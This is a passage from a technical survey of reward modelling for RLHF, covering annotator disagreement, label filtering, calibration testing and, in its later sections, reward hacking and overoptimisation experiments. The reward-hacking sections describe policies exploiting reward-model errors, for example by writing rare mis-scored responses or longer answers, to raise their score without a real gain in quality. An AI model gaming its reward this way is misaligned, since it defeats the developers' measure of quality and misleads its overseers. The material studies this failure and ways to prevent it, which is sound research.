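1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who chose each response.
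2. Find the pairs on which the ensemble's vote still differs from the annotators' split.
3. Train another reward model to correct those differences, and add it to the ensemble.
4. Adjust all the weights, then repeat from step 2.

The formula printed for step 3 appears to be wrong. It sets the new model's target to p − p̂, where p is the share of people who chose A and p̂ is the ensemble's current vote for A. If the two already match, the target is zero for A and also zero for B, though the two probabilities should add up to 1. For a new model with weight α, a consistent target is

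(p − (1 − α) × p̂) / α

If 70% of people prefer A and the first model, with a weight of 0.7, votes for A, a second model with a weight of 0.3 gets a target of (0.7 − 0.7) / 0.3 = 0. The second model should therefore vote for B, which gives the correct 70/30 split. Halpern and colleagues mention that targets can exceed 1, which is possible with this formula but not with the printed one.

They prove that a small ensemble can be enough, since the number of models needed for a mean squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They also prove that developers can remove members with extreme views with limited loss of calibration, but this guarantee is weak when people are deeply divided. A model counts as extreme only if it disagrees with people more than β times as often as the best possible model, where β (unrelated to the KL penalty) is at least 2. On MultiPref, the average majority is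 63%, so even the best model disagrees with people about 37% of the time. At β = 2, the theorem's upper bound on the weight held by extreme models is a trivial 100%, and above 2.7 no model could disagree often enough to count as extreme.

In experiments on four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had lower error on new prompts than any single model that predicts that everyone prefers the same response in a pair. Such a model is easy to beat. On MultiPref, the best one has an error of at least 0.137, while predicting a 50:50 split on every pair gives an error of at most 0.065. A reward model paired with its exact opposite would predict that split without learning anything about people's views. An ordinary reward model would have been a fairer comparison because it also predicts probabilities.

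A member of the ensemble also doesn't necessarily represent a real group. Developers can't identify types of annotator from pairwise labels alone, so they can't call one model "older users" just because it gives longer answers higher scores.

### Reward models for particular groups

If the developer knows which annotator gave each label, it can train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the typical approach as clustering annotators by demographics or by their apparent preferences, then fitting a reward model to each cluster.

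Group labels carry some information. Ali and colleagues trained policies on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, and those trained on women's toxicity ratings produced slightly less toxic responses than those trained on men's (a difference of 0.035). But members of the same group disagreed a lot. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group they compared, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model trained on one group's ratings can therefore exclude minority views within that group, just as a general model does.

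*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual filter. The method starts with a general reward model, called the global model, and labels collected from one country. It drops the pairs on which the country's labels agree with the global model and keeps those on which they disagree, which are exactly the pairs a developer would throw away when cleaning the data by the sign of the gap.

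They also reduce the weight of the strongest contradictions. With their default setting, a label has a weight of

e^(global score of chosen − global score of rejected)

capped at 1. A label that contradicts the global model by 0.3 points has a weight of 0.74, and one that contradicts it by 2 points has a weight of 0.14.

They tested the method on seven countries in PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people around the world. The table shows average accuracy for OpenAssistant's model, the smaller of the two they started from. By definition, the global model is always wrong on the pairs in the last column.

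| Training pairs from the country | All test pairs | Test pairs that contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| All, weighted | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Contradicting pairs only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Contradicting pairs, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Same method after tuning | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Training only on contradictions taught the model to reverse the global model's preferences even where the country shared them. Weighting prevented most of that damage. The filter also beat a random selection of the same size, 63.7% to 60.3%, so the choice of pairs mattered.

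The tuned version had the best overall accuracy, but it was hardly better than ordinary training at predicting the country's distinctive preferences. The untuned version was 12 points better on those pairs and lost less than a point overall, so it is the better choice for a developer who wants to represent the minority. Oh and colleagues warn, however, that a high score on those pairs can indicate a biased model, because a label that strongly contradicts the global model is more likely to be an error. That may be true on average, but the rule also gives the least weight to the preferences that most distinguish a country.

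The results were weaker with a larger starting model, Tülu 3. Filtering and weighting together gave 61.8% at best, below the global model's 62.6%. All the data were in English. Oh and colleagues also warn that treating a country as one group can hide minorities within it.

### Responses people accept but do not rank first

A comparison records which response someone prefers, but not whether they would also find the other acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. In one example, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

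Three people judged each of 107 prompts. On 85 of them (79%), at least two of the three people accepted more than one response. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard others that a majority also found acceptable.

Participants often found several responses acceptable, but the 79% figure does not show that they agreed about which ones. They accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Under a stricter rule that required all three people to accept a response, 21.5% of prompts had more than one that qualified, compared with 18% expected by chance.

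Even so, in a forced choice, a person who narrowly prefers one of two good answers gives the same label as a person who rejects one as offensive. Adding the scores together doesn't help, because Bradley-Terry scores have no zero point that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Asking "would the other response also be acceptable?" after each comparison would supply that information with one extra click. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the benefit of asking the question remains untested.

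### A policy must still choose one answer

One objection to keeping disagreement is that the policy still has to choose a response. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the best single policy for people with different preferences maximises their average reward, and that learning this average requires information about the annotators. Even when a reward model captures a 70 to 30 split exactly, the policy may rarely write the response the minority prefers. In the earlier example, the policy writes B 30% of the time with β = 1, 16% of the time with β = 0.5, and only about once in 4,800 responses with β = 0.1.

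Sampling responses in proportion to people's preferences would keep B in the policy's output, but if users don't know which response they will get, 58% of them receive the one they prefer (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if the policy always writes A. Sampling makes more sense for stories or lists of ideas, where one person may ask many times and want variety.

The policy often doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It can ask what an unclear request means, offer two versions, or follow a preference the user has stated. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) proposes personalising style, tone, length and technical level, but keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Length, format and unclear requests cause much of the disagreement in preference data, so varying the answer in these ways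 would address many contested pairs. The developer would still have to decide for everyone whether to refuse a borderline request.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a personalised system can represent a wide range of views across the population and still tell each user only what they already believe. This is a serious concern for political or moral questions, but much less so for style preferences such as short answers.

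### Some dissent is error

Another objection is that some minority labels are mistakes, and the methods that remove sincere minority views are also very effective at removing these errors. If everyone prefers A but 5% of labels are slips, majority voting among three people cuts the error rate to 0.7%, and keeping only the pairs on which all three agree cuts it to about 0.015%.

Developers can't solve this by finding and removing careless annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people judged similar items and found a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators. Experts are not a neutral authority either. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the crowd workers and screened experts who labelled MultiPref and found that the two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs. Their labels still produced the same ranking of the six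 language models, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the disagreement.

The best reply is to handle pairs according to the kind of question they involve. Majority voting is sensible for a question with a correct answer, where dissent is probably a mistake. For a question of taste, the developer should keep the split between annotators in the data. If it's unclear which kind of question a pair involves, asking some annotators again will show whether they stand by their labels. In every case it makes sense to store the individual labels, because a developer who keeps only the majority can't recover them later.

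### Small groups give few labels

The hardest objection is that a small group may contribute too few labels to measure its views precisely. If 3% of annotators belong to a group and the dataset has 10,000 labels, the group contributed about 300. If those are spread evenly over ten kinds of disagreement, each kind has about 30 labels, enough to estimate the group's split only to within about 18 percentage points.

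One response is to pool data across annotators. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few reward functions from everyone's labels and represents each annotator as a weighted mixture of them. With five shared functions, the developer has to estimate only four numbers for each person, because the weights add up to 1. Starting from a global model, as Oh and colleagues do, also reduces the data needed. But both approaches work best when a group cares about the same things as other annotators and only weighs them differently. If its members care about something that nobody else's labels reflect, the shared functions may not be able to express it.

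Ensembles that don't use annotators' identities do little to protect small groups. If 3% of people prefer B and the ensemble gives B no votes, the squared error on that pair is only 0.0009, so an ensemble can look well calibrated even when it gives the group's preference no weight. The developer can instead recruit more annotators from the group to raise its labels from a few hundred to a few thousand, then weight them down to the group's real share when training a model for everyone.

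## Testing calibration

Every treatment described so far changes how far apart a reward model scores two responses. Measuring this requires testing calibration, not just accuracy. Across many pairs where a calibrated model predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer response A, people choose A about 70% of the time.

### How to run the test

The test needs pairs that the developer set aside at random before any filtering, with labels from several annotators in the pool whose preferences the model should predict. It takes four steps:

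1. Decide which response in each pair counts as A without looking at the labels, for example by tossing a coin.
2. Calculate the predicted share for A, which is σ(A's score − B's score).
3. Sort the pairs into bins by predicted share, such as 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on.
4. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the share of labels that favour A.

A plot of the actual shares against the predicted ones is a reliability curve, and for a calibrated model it follows the diagonal. If A wins 78% of the labels in a bin where the average prediction is 90%, the model is overconfident there by 12 points. The expected calibration error averages these differences:

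calibration error = Σ (bin's share of all labels) × |actual share for A − average prediction|

Choosing A by coin toss matters because preference datasets usually store the winner first. If A is always the preferred response, it wins every comparison in every bin, whatever the model predicts. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, avoid this by entering each pair twice, once in each order. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models on simulated control tasks, always puts the preferred item second, so its reliability diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities.

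Even a perfectly calibrated model will not have a measured calibration error of exactly zero. In a bin near 50%, chance alone produces an average difference between the predicted and observed rates of about 4 points with 100 labels and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

A low calibration error is also not enough. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because a coin toss decided which response was A, but it is useless. Log loss, the soft-label loss from earlier, reveals this when measured on test pairs with the actual share for A as the target. A model that always predicts 50% gets a log loss of 0.693.

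Shen and colleagues' results show why both measures are necessary. When they randomly flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's training labels, the reward model's calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The flipped labels taught the model nothing about people's preferences, but they pulled its overconfident predictions towards 50%.

One label per pair is enough to draw the calibration curve, as long as it comes from a randomly chosen annotator. Extra labels show whether the model separates close pairs from clear ones. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of annotators will prefer the first response in each of 1,000 pairs, but the true share is 90% for half of the pairs and 50% for the rest. The average is still 70%, so the curve doesn't show the error. With two labels per pair, the annotators will agree on about 66% of the pairs, whereas they would agree on only 58% if every pair were split 70 to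 30.

The developer should not use the same labels to sort the pairs and to score the model. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer response A in every pair. If three annotators label each pair, A wins 93% of the unanimous ones, so a calibrated model, which predicts 70%, looks underconfident on them. With five labels per pair, the developer could use three to sort the pairs into "agreed" and "split" and the other two to test the predictions.

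### Why a filtered test set hides the damage

Suppose a developer keeps only unanimous pairs in both the training and test data. On pairs where 70% of people would prefer A, the filtered reward model learns a reward gap of 2.54 and predicts a 93% preference for A. An unfiltered model learns a gap of 0.85 and predicts 70%. The table gives both models' log loss on each kind of test set.

| Reward model | Filtered test set | Unfiltered test set |
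|---|---|---|
| Trained on all labels (gap 0.85) | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Trained on unanimous pairs (gap 2.54) | 0.26 | 0.84 |

On the filtered test set, the overconfident model looks perfectly calibrated and much better than the one that isn't overconfident. On the unfiltered set, the overconfident model does worse than predicting 50% every time. The two models are equally accurate on each set.

Test labels decided by majority vote cause the same problem. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using a small classifier rather than a reward model. In one of the three groups of examples, the true split is 70 to 30, but majority voting gives every example the same label. After a standard adjustment fitted to the voted labels, the calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64%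 when measured against labels drawn from the true split.

Public benchmarks share this limitation, because most of their pairs have one agreed answer. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of public reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. These results show whether a model's confidence matches how often it picks the correct response, but not whether it would predict 60% for a pair on which people split 60 to 40.

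### Selecting by gap size and selecting by label

Whether a filter distorts the gaps depends on whether it looks at the labels. Suppose it keeps a label for A with probability k_A and a label for B with probability k_B. If p is the true share for A, the remaining labels favour A in the ratio p × k_A to (1 − p) × k_B, so

best gap after filtering = true gap + ln(k_A / k_B)

A filter that drops pairs with small predicted gaps, without looking at the labels, treats labels for A and B alike. Then k_A equals k_B, the extra term is zero, and the fit is consistent, meaning the learned gaps approach the true ones as the data grow. This can hold even for the near-ties that the filter removed. If A and B each score 2 higher than C, the model can learn that A and B are about equal without a direct comparison between them.

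The guarantee requires a correctly specified model, meaning that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and the reward model can represent the true scores. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. The DPO policies described earlier that were trained only on clear translation pairs had large gaps on ties, in both directions.

A filter that drops labels because they disagree with a model, or with other annotators, keeps different fractions of the labels for A and for B (k_A and k_B). On pairs where 70% of people prefer A, removing half of the labels for B adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the reward gap that best fits the labels, raising it from 0.85 to 1.54. Removing all of the labels for B makes the gap infinite.

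Keeping only pairs on which all n annotators agree multiplies every gap by n. All n choose A with probability pⁿ and all choose B with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the logarithm of that ratio is n times the true gap. When p = 0.7, the true gap is 0.847, and the filter raises it to 2.54 with three annotators and 4.24 with five.

Statisticians have long known how to correct for selection by label. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, preferentially keep the labels to which an earlier model gave a low probability, which is the reverse of an agreement filter. Because they know how likely each label was to be kept, they can remove the distortion, and their estimates remain consistent if the earlier model's were. *Maximum sampled conditional likelihood for informative subsampling* (2020) extends this kind of correction to other statistical models. A developer who randomly drops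 half of the disputed labels could correct for this by adding ln(k_A / k_B) to the score gap in the training loss, where k_A and k_B are the probabilities of keeping a label that favors A or B, and leaving it out when using the scores. Nothing can correct for a filter that dropped every disputed label, because one of these probabilities is then zero.

Filtering pairs by the size of their score gap can accidentally select them by label if the scoring model was trained on those labels. Suppose a model would score A 0.85 above B without training on the pair's label, and training on it moves the gap by 0.5. A label for A raises the gap to 1.35, and a label for B lowers it to 0.35. A filter with a cut-off of 1 then keeps the pair if it is labelled A and drops it if it is labelled B. The effect is smaller if the model barely memorises individual labels, and scoring each pair with a model that did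 not train on it avoids the problem.

### Higher predicted probabilities in Lin and colleagues' experiment

Lin and colleagues tested a size filter on HH-RLHF. They scored the training pairs with a reward model that had trained on those same pairs, then measured what they call "calibrated accuracy" on 1,000 test pairs. This is the average of σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's.

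As Lin and colleagues filtered out more pairs, this average rose, while actual accuracy stayed about the same. When they used random subsets of the same sizes, the average fell. They conclude that pairs with small gaps impair the reward model.

But the average would also rise if the filtered models were overconfident. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A in every test pair. A calibrated model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.7 when A was chosen and 0.3 when B was, so its average is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Tripling every reward gap raises the average to 0.67 and leaves accuracy at 70%, but log loss worsens from 0.61 to 0.84. Larger gaps keep raising the average until the model is certain about every pair. A perfectly calibrated model's average is therefore below its accuracy, unless every probability it gives is 0, 0.5 or 1.

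The result doesn't prove overconfidence either. If the filter had selected purely by size, and both fits had converged on a correctly specified model, the filtered model would have learned the same gaps as the unfiltered one. Since its predictions changed, at least one of those conditions failed. The original model may have been underconfident because it had not trained for long enough, in which case the wider gaps were an improvement. Too little training would also explain why smaller random subsets gave lower averages.

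The 1,000 test pairs could help decide between these explanations. In a calibrated model, the probability given to the higher-scored response in each pair, averaged over the test set, equals the model's accuracy. If this average exceeds accuracy by clearly more than 3 percentage points, roughly the margin of error with 1,000 labels, the model is overconfident. Log loss should also fall if filtering helped and rise if filtering only inflated the scores.

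If many of the test labels are careless mistakes, a model can look overconfident against them and still match what people would choose on careful reflection. To test for this, a developer could have several annotators from the original pool carefully relabel a few hundred of the test pairs and check whether the disagreement disappears.

### Can filtering cancel out label noise?

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, give a reason to welcome some inflation. They assume that each label comes from the true gap plus a random error:

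probability of choosing A = σ(true gap + error)

When the true gap is positive, errors in one direction lower this probability more than equal errors in the other direction raise it. The average probability therefore moves towards 50%, and the fitted parameters shrink. With very large errors, the labels are random and the best-fitting parameters are zero. Selecting pairs with large measured gaps makes the fitted parameters grow, because those pairs are more likely to have errors in the winner's favour. Deng and colleagues argue that this growth can offset the shrinkage.

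The argument is sound but limited. The flipped labels in UltraFeedback show that noise pulls a real reward model's predictions towards 50%, but it is difficult for a filter to inflate every pair's gap by the right amount. Suppose annotators accidentally reverse 10% of labels. A pair with a true share of 70% then has an observed share of 66%, and removing 17% of the dissenting labels restores the correct gap. A pair with a true gap of 5 has an observed gap of only 2.14, and a filter would have to remove 94% of the dissenting labels to restore the true gap. A filter that removes half of the dissenting labels from every pair therefore removes too many from the first pair and too few from the second. A filter that removes only labels contradicting a wide gap comes closer to the correction needed.

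The offset is also undesirable if the apparent error is just an annotator's own taste, because the smaller gap is then correct.

Deng and colleagues tested their method on policies trained with DPO. Their filter uses signed gaps from more than one model and excludes pairs whose combined evidence goes against the label, so it selects by label. Policies trained on the best 10% of UltraFeedback scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, than policies trained on the whole dataset. Deng and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the two effects cancelled out. They also consider regularisation or early stopping essential to keep the parameters from growing without limit.

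### Large errors under ordinal losses

Ordinal losses instead limit the gaps by learning how wide a gap each strength rating implies. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their symmetric ordinal model made much less severe errors on RewardBench than a plain Bradley-Terry model. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 points higher on average, and up to about 20 points higher. For the ordinal model, the average was 0.50 and the maximum about 2.5. They describe this as substantially better calibration.

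However, these are raw scores, and the two models may use different scales. Dividing all of the plain model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6, without changing any rankings. Those figures are almost exactly the ordinal model's. The ordinal model's penalty on large thresholds also keeps its scores small.

A smaller scale can still help if the plain model was overconfident, since an error of 20 points amounts to near-certainty in the wrong answer. But a developer could get the same benefit by rescaling the plain model's scores. To show that the ordinal loss does more, the comparison would need to measure calibration error or log loss after giving each model its best scale. It should also use the ordinal model's own formula, which gives the chance that people rate A better as σ(gap − t), where t is the threshold between "no difference" and "slightly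 better".

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7% for a baseline model and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of its method. These figures are based on ratings of individual responses, grouped into bad, normal and good, so they don't describe how people split between two responses. Accuracy also rose, from 70% to 81% and 91%, and a confident model becomes better calibrated just by being right more often.

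### Rescaling the scores

The simplest repair for inflated gaps is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by the same number T:

predicted share for A = σ(gap / T)

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on unfiltered, held-out labels, then checks the result on other held-out pairs. For a model trained only on pairs where three annotators all agreed, T should be about 3. Applying T doesn't change rankings or accuracy.

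*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rescaling can improve a classifier that rates the severity of cyberbullying. Five annotators rated each comment, and the classifier was trained on the most common rating. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of annotators choosing each rating. A perfect model could not have scored below about 0.069, because five labels give only a rough estimate of the true shares.

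The classifier started at 0.294, and a single temperature reduced this to 0.182, which is half of the possible improvement. An adjustment with 12 parameters, fitted to all the annotators' ratings, reached 0.144. Retraining on all the ratings and then applying the same adjustment reached 0.137. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, a single temperature achieved 63% and 27% of the possible improvement, so a developer can't assume it will always achieve half.

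When choosing T, the kind of label matters more than the number of labels per pair. Tao and colleagues compared methods on a language-understanding dataset with 100 annotations per example. Fitting the temperature to majority labels left one model with a calibration error of 10.6%. Fitting it to all the annotations reduced the error to 3.2%, and using one randomly chosen annotation per example did just as well, at 2.8%. Majority labels hide disagreement among annotators, so the fitted temperature is too low.

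One unfiltered label on each of many pairs is enough to fit a reward model's scale factor. A set of 1,000 labels determines it to within about 12% if the rescaled gaps are typically about 1.3.

A single factor cannot repair these problems:

- **Wrong rankings.** Dividing by a positive number never changes which response scores higher, so it can't restore a preference that the filter reversed.
- **Uneven inflation.** Removing half of the dissenting labels adds 0.69 to every gap. A true gap of 0.1 becomes 0.79, almost eight times too wide, while a true gap of 3 becomes 3.69, only 23% too wide.
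- **Overconfidence on contested pairs.** The majority-label model that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref was about equally confident on agreed and contested pairs, so any T that corrects the contested pairs makes it too cautious on the agreed ones.

Using a separate T for each type of prompt would help with the last problem if, say, annotators mostly agree on factual questions and mostly disagree on requests for advice. This is safe because a reward model only compares responses to the same prompt. Separate values of T would not help when agreed and contested pairs come from the same type of prompt.

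Calibration also depends on which pairs the developer tests. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a judge calibrated on one distribution of comparisons may not be calibrated on a selected set. The same applies to reward models, so the test should include responses from the current policy as well as pairs from the original dataset.

### Expected effect of each treatment

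The table shows the effect of each treatment on many similar pairs where 70% of people sincerely prefer A. The correct gap is 0.85. The figures assume that the model does not memorise individual labels, except in the row that mentions memorising. If some labels were mistakes, the correct gap would be wider than the recorded labels suggest, and widening the gap slightly could help.

| Treatment | Best gap | Can one scale factor repair all pairs? |
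|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 0.85 | Not needed |
| Drop small gaps, scored by a held-out model | 0.85 | Not needed |
| Drop small gaps, scored by a model that memorised some of the labels | Above 0.85 | Partly |
| Remove half of the dissenting labels | 1.54 | No |
| Flip half of the dissenting labels | 1.73 | No |
| Remove or flip all dissenting labels | Infinite | No |
| Use the majority label of three annotators | 1.29 | Mostly |
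| Keep only pairs with three unanimous annotators | 2.54 | Yes |
| Add a margin of 1 to every label | 1.43 | Partly |
| Give every winner a soft label of 0.75 | 0.41 | Partly |
| Weight labels for A by 1 and labels for B by 3 | −0.25 | No |
| Use an ordinal loss | Depends on the strength ratings | Depends on the thresholds |
| Smooth labels by 10% | 0.66 | Partly |
| Correct for a 10% flip rate when there are no flips | 1.10 | Partly |

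## Testing for reward hacking

A calibration test can miss reward hacking, in which a policy's score rises without a matching gain in quality. The test uses pairs that people have already labelled, while policy training searches through new responses for the ones the reward model scores highest.

Suppose the starting model writes one odd kind of response 0.1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above everything else. An error that rare hardly changes average calibration, but the optimal policy writes that response 1.2% of the time at β = 2, 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5.

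### Four possible causes

The treatment of weak pairs could lead to reward hacking in four ways:

- The reward model memorises wrong labels, and then gives responses like the wrongly chosen ones scores that are too high.
- A filter leaves mostly easy contrasts, which the reward model can separate by a surface feature such as length. The policy then learns to write longer responses.
- A filter or a margin inflates the score gaps, which weakens the KL penalty.
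- A filter removes the close calls. Once the policy's responses are all fairly good, the reward model has nothing but close calls to judge, and it has never trained on them.

Memorised errors are a reason to filter, and the other three are reasons for caution.

### The standard experiment

Asking people to rate responses at every stage of training would cost too much, so researchers use a gold reward instead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With a step added for corrupting labels, the experiment runs like this:

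1. Choose a large reward model and treat its scores as the truth.
2. Use those scores to label pairs of responses.
3. Corrupt some labels, for example by flipping 25% of them at random, and apply a treatment such as a filter.
4. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the result.
5. Optimise a policy against the proxy and save copies of it along the way.
6. Score each copy's responses with both reward models, and plot both scores against the KL divergence from the starting model.

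Best-of-N sampling is a version of step 5 that takes less compute. It draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64 and 8.2 for N = 10,000.

The proxy's score normally keeps rising. The gold reward rises at first, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted its gain with two simple curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

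best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a measures how fast quality improves at the start, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If label noise doubled b and left a unchanged, the maximum gain would halve and would occur at a quarter of the KL divergence.

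A treatment helps if it gives a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence. Comparing policies at the same β can mislead, because tripling every score gap has exactly the same effect as dividing β by three:

exp(3 × reward/β) = exp(reward/(β/3))

In the earlier case, 70% of people prefer A. With β = 0.5, the correct gap of 0.85 moves the policy to a KL divergence of 0.26, and the tripled gap moves it to 0.66. Both policies lie on the same curve, and the tripled gap only moves the policy further along it.

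### Early studies with corrupted labels

In the 2022 study, the gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave a higher gold reward. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so it had much the same effect as early stopping.

Later studies combined several reward models, and two of them also added wrong labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25% of labels and reduced overoptimisation by using the lowest score in the ensemble or by subtracting a penalty when its members' scores differed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members can share an error. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024)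 averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, so the result takes no more compute to run than one model. With 25% of labels corrupted, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did.

These experiments support the idea that memorised errors cause reward hacking. But randomly flipping labels affects obvious pairs as often as close ones, so the results apply to mislabelled pairs and not to near-ties or contested pairs.

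### Memorised errors

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed collaborative reward modelling, ran a similar experiment. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on clean labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped at random, then trained a policy with each. A public 6.9-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. With clean labels, the gold reward kept improving. With flipped labels, it fell late in training, and the policy moved further from its starting model. On helpfulness prompts, the policy from clean labels had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the policy from flipped labels.

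The larger KL divergence suggests that the noisy reward model scored some responses far too high. If a reward model does not memorise labels, random flips shrink the gaps between its rewards. With 30% of labels flipped, for example, a true gap of 2 becomes 0.63. Smaller gaps act like a larger β, so the policy should have stayed closer to its starting model. Zhang and colleagues' usual recipe makes two passes over the data, which makes memorisation more likely. Automatic reward rescaling, which is common in training programs, could also explain the result because it would cancel the shrinkage.

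Zhang and colleagues plotted the gold reward and the KL divergence separately against training steps. The noisy policy had a higher KL divergence, which alone may explain part of the decline in its gold reward. They ran this test only for ordinary reward models, so we still don't know whether collaborative training reduces reward hacking.

In another experiment, they trained reward models for several passes on about 17,000 HH-RLHF dialogues and recorded each pair's loss. They then trained new reward models on different halves of the data and used each one to train a policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with reference responses. The table shows wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

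| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness, won / lost | Harmlessness, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the lowest loss | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Half with the highest loss | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Half with the most variable loss | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the pairs in the last row "ambiguous", and they found pairs there that people struggle to tell apart. But a near-tie that the model never memorises should have a loss that stays close to 0.69 across passes. A loss that varies a lot may well have started high and dropped once the model memorised the label. The poor result for this group is therefore better evidence against training on memorised labels than against training on near-ties. The experiment also has no random half as a control.

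Zhang and colleagues tested their method on policies trained with DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, ordinary DPO's win rate, counting a tie as half a win, fell from 68.5% with the original labels to 46.5% with 40% of them flipped. The win rates of the two policies trained together fell less, from 67.5% to 61% and from 64.5% to 63%. On this task, filtering protected well against added errors but gave no benefit without them. Averaged over three tasks and three noise levels, the method scored 76.3%, compared with 71.6% for the unbiased noise correction.

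### A reward model built to resist noise

Developers can also change the reward model instead of the data. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each score from many features:

score = sum over features of (strength in this response × weight shared by all responses)

Both factors are non-negative random variables, and the training loss pulls them towards a prior that favours small values. This is meant to make the model rely on few features and drop those that only help it fit stray labels.

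Duan and colleagues trained reward models from two 2-billion-parameter language models on 40,000 pairs. These are the averages of the two results on RewardBench:

| Reward model | Original labels | 25% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.1% | 64.3% |
| Margin | 69.5% | 68.0% |
| Label smoothing | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Bayesian non-negative | 76.1% | 74.1% |

The Bayesian model lost 2 points to the noise and the plain one lost almost 6. Label smoothing did slightly better with the noise than without it. Wrong labels are very unlikely to have helped, so differences of a point or two mean little here. With 400,000 noisy pairs, the Bayesian model's lead over the plain one shrank from 6.5 points for one language model and 13.1 for the other to about 3 for each. That fits the idea that errors do less harm when there is enough data to average them out.

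Duan and colleagues report that in a best-of-N test, the plain reward model showed reward hacking as the KL divergence grew, while the Bayesian model's scores stayed in line with the gold reward. This is the paper's most direct evidence for the claim in its title.

The results for policies trained with reinforcement learning are weaker than reported because the starting models' printed averages are wrong. Duan and colleagues trained two policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report an average of 62.8% for the first starting model, but its eight scores average 67.5%, so the policy gained 7.5 points, not 12.2. One trivia benchmark accounts for about two thirds of that gain. The second starting model's scores average 62.1%, not the printed 55.7%, which reduces the policy's gain from 6.6 points to 0.2. The reward model used for both policies was also trained on carefully curated data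 with no added noise.

### Easy contrasts and surface features

The best evidence that easy pairs teach shortcuts comes from a reward model that Wang and colleagues trained only on the tenth of HH-RLHF pairs with the widest gaps. As its training loss fell towards zero, its validation loss rose. Soft labels kept the training loss from reaching zero and clearly improved validation accuracy. A margin alone helped only a little, but combining it with soft labels worked well. Wang and colleagues did not identify the surface patterns that they think the plain model learned.

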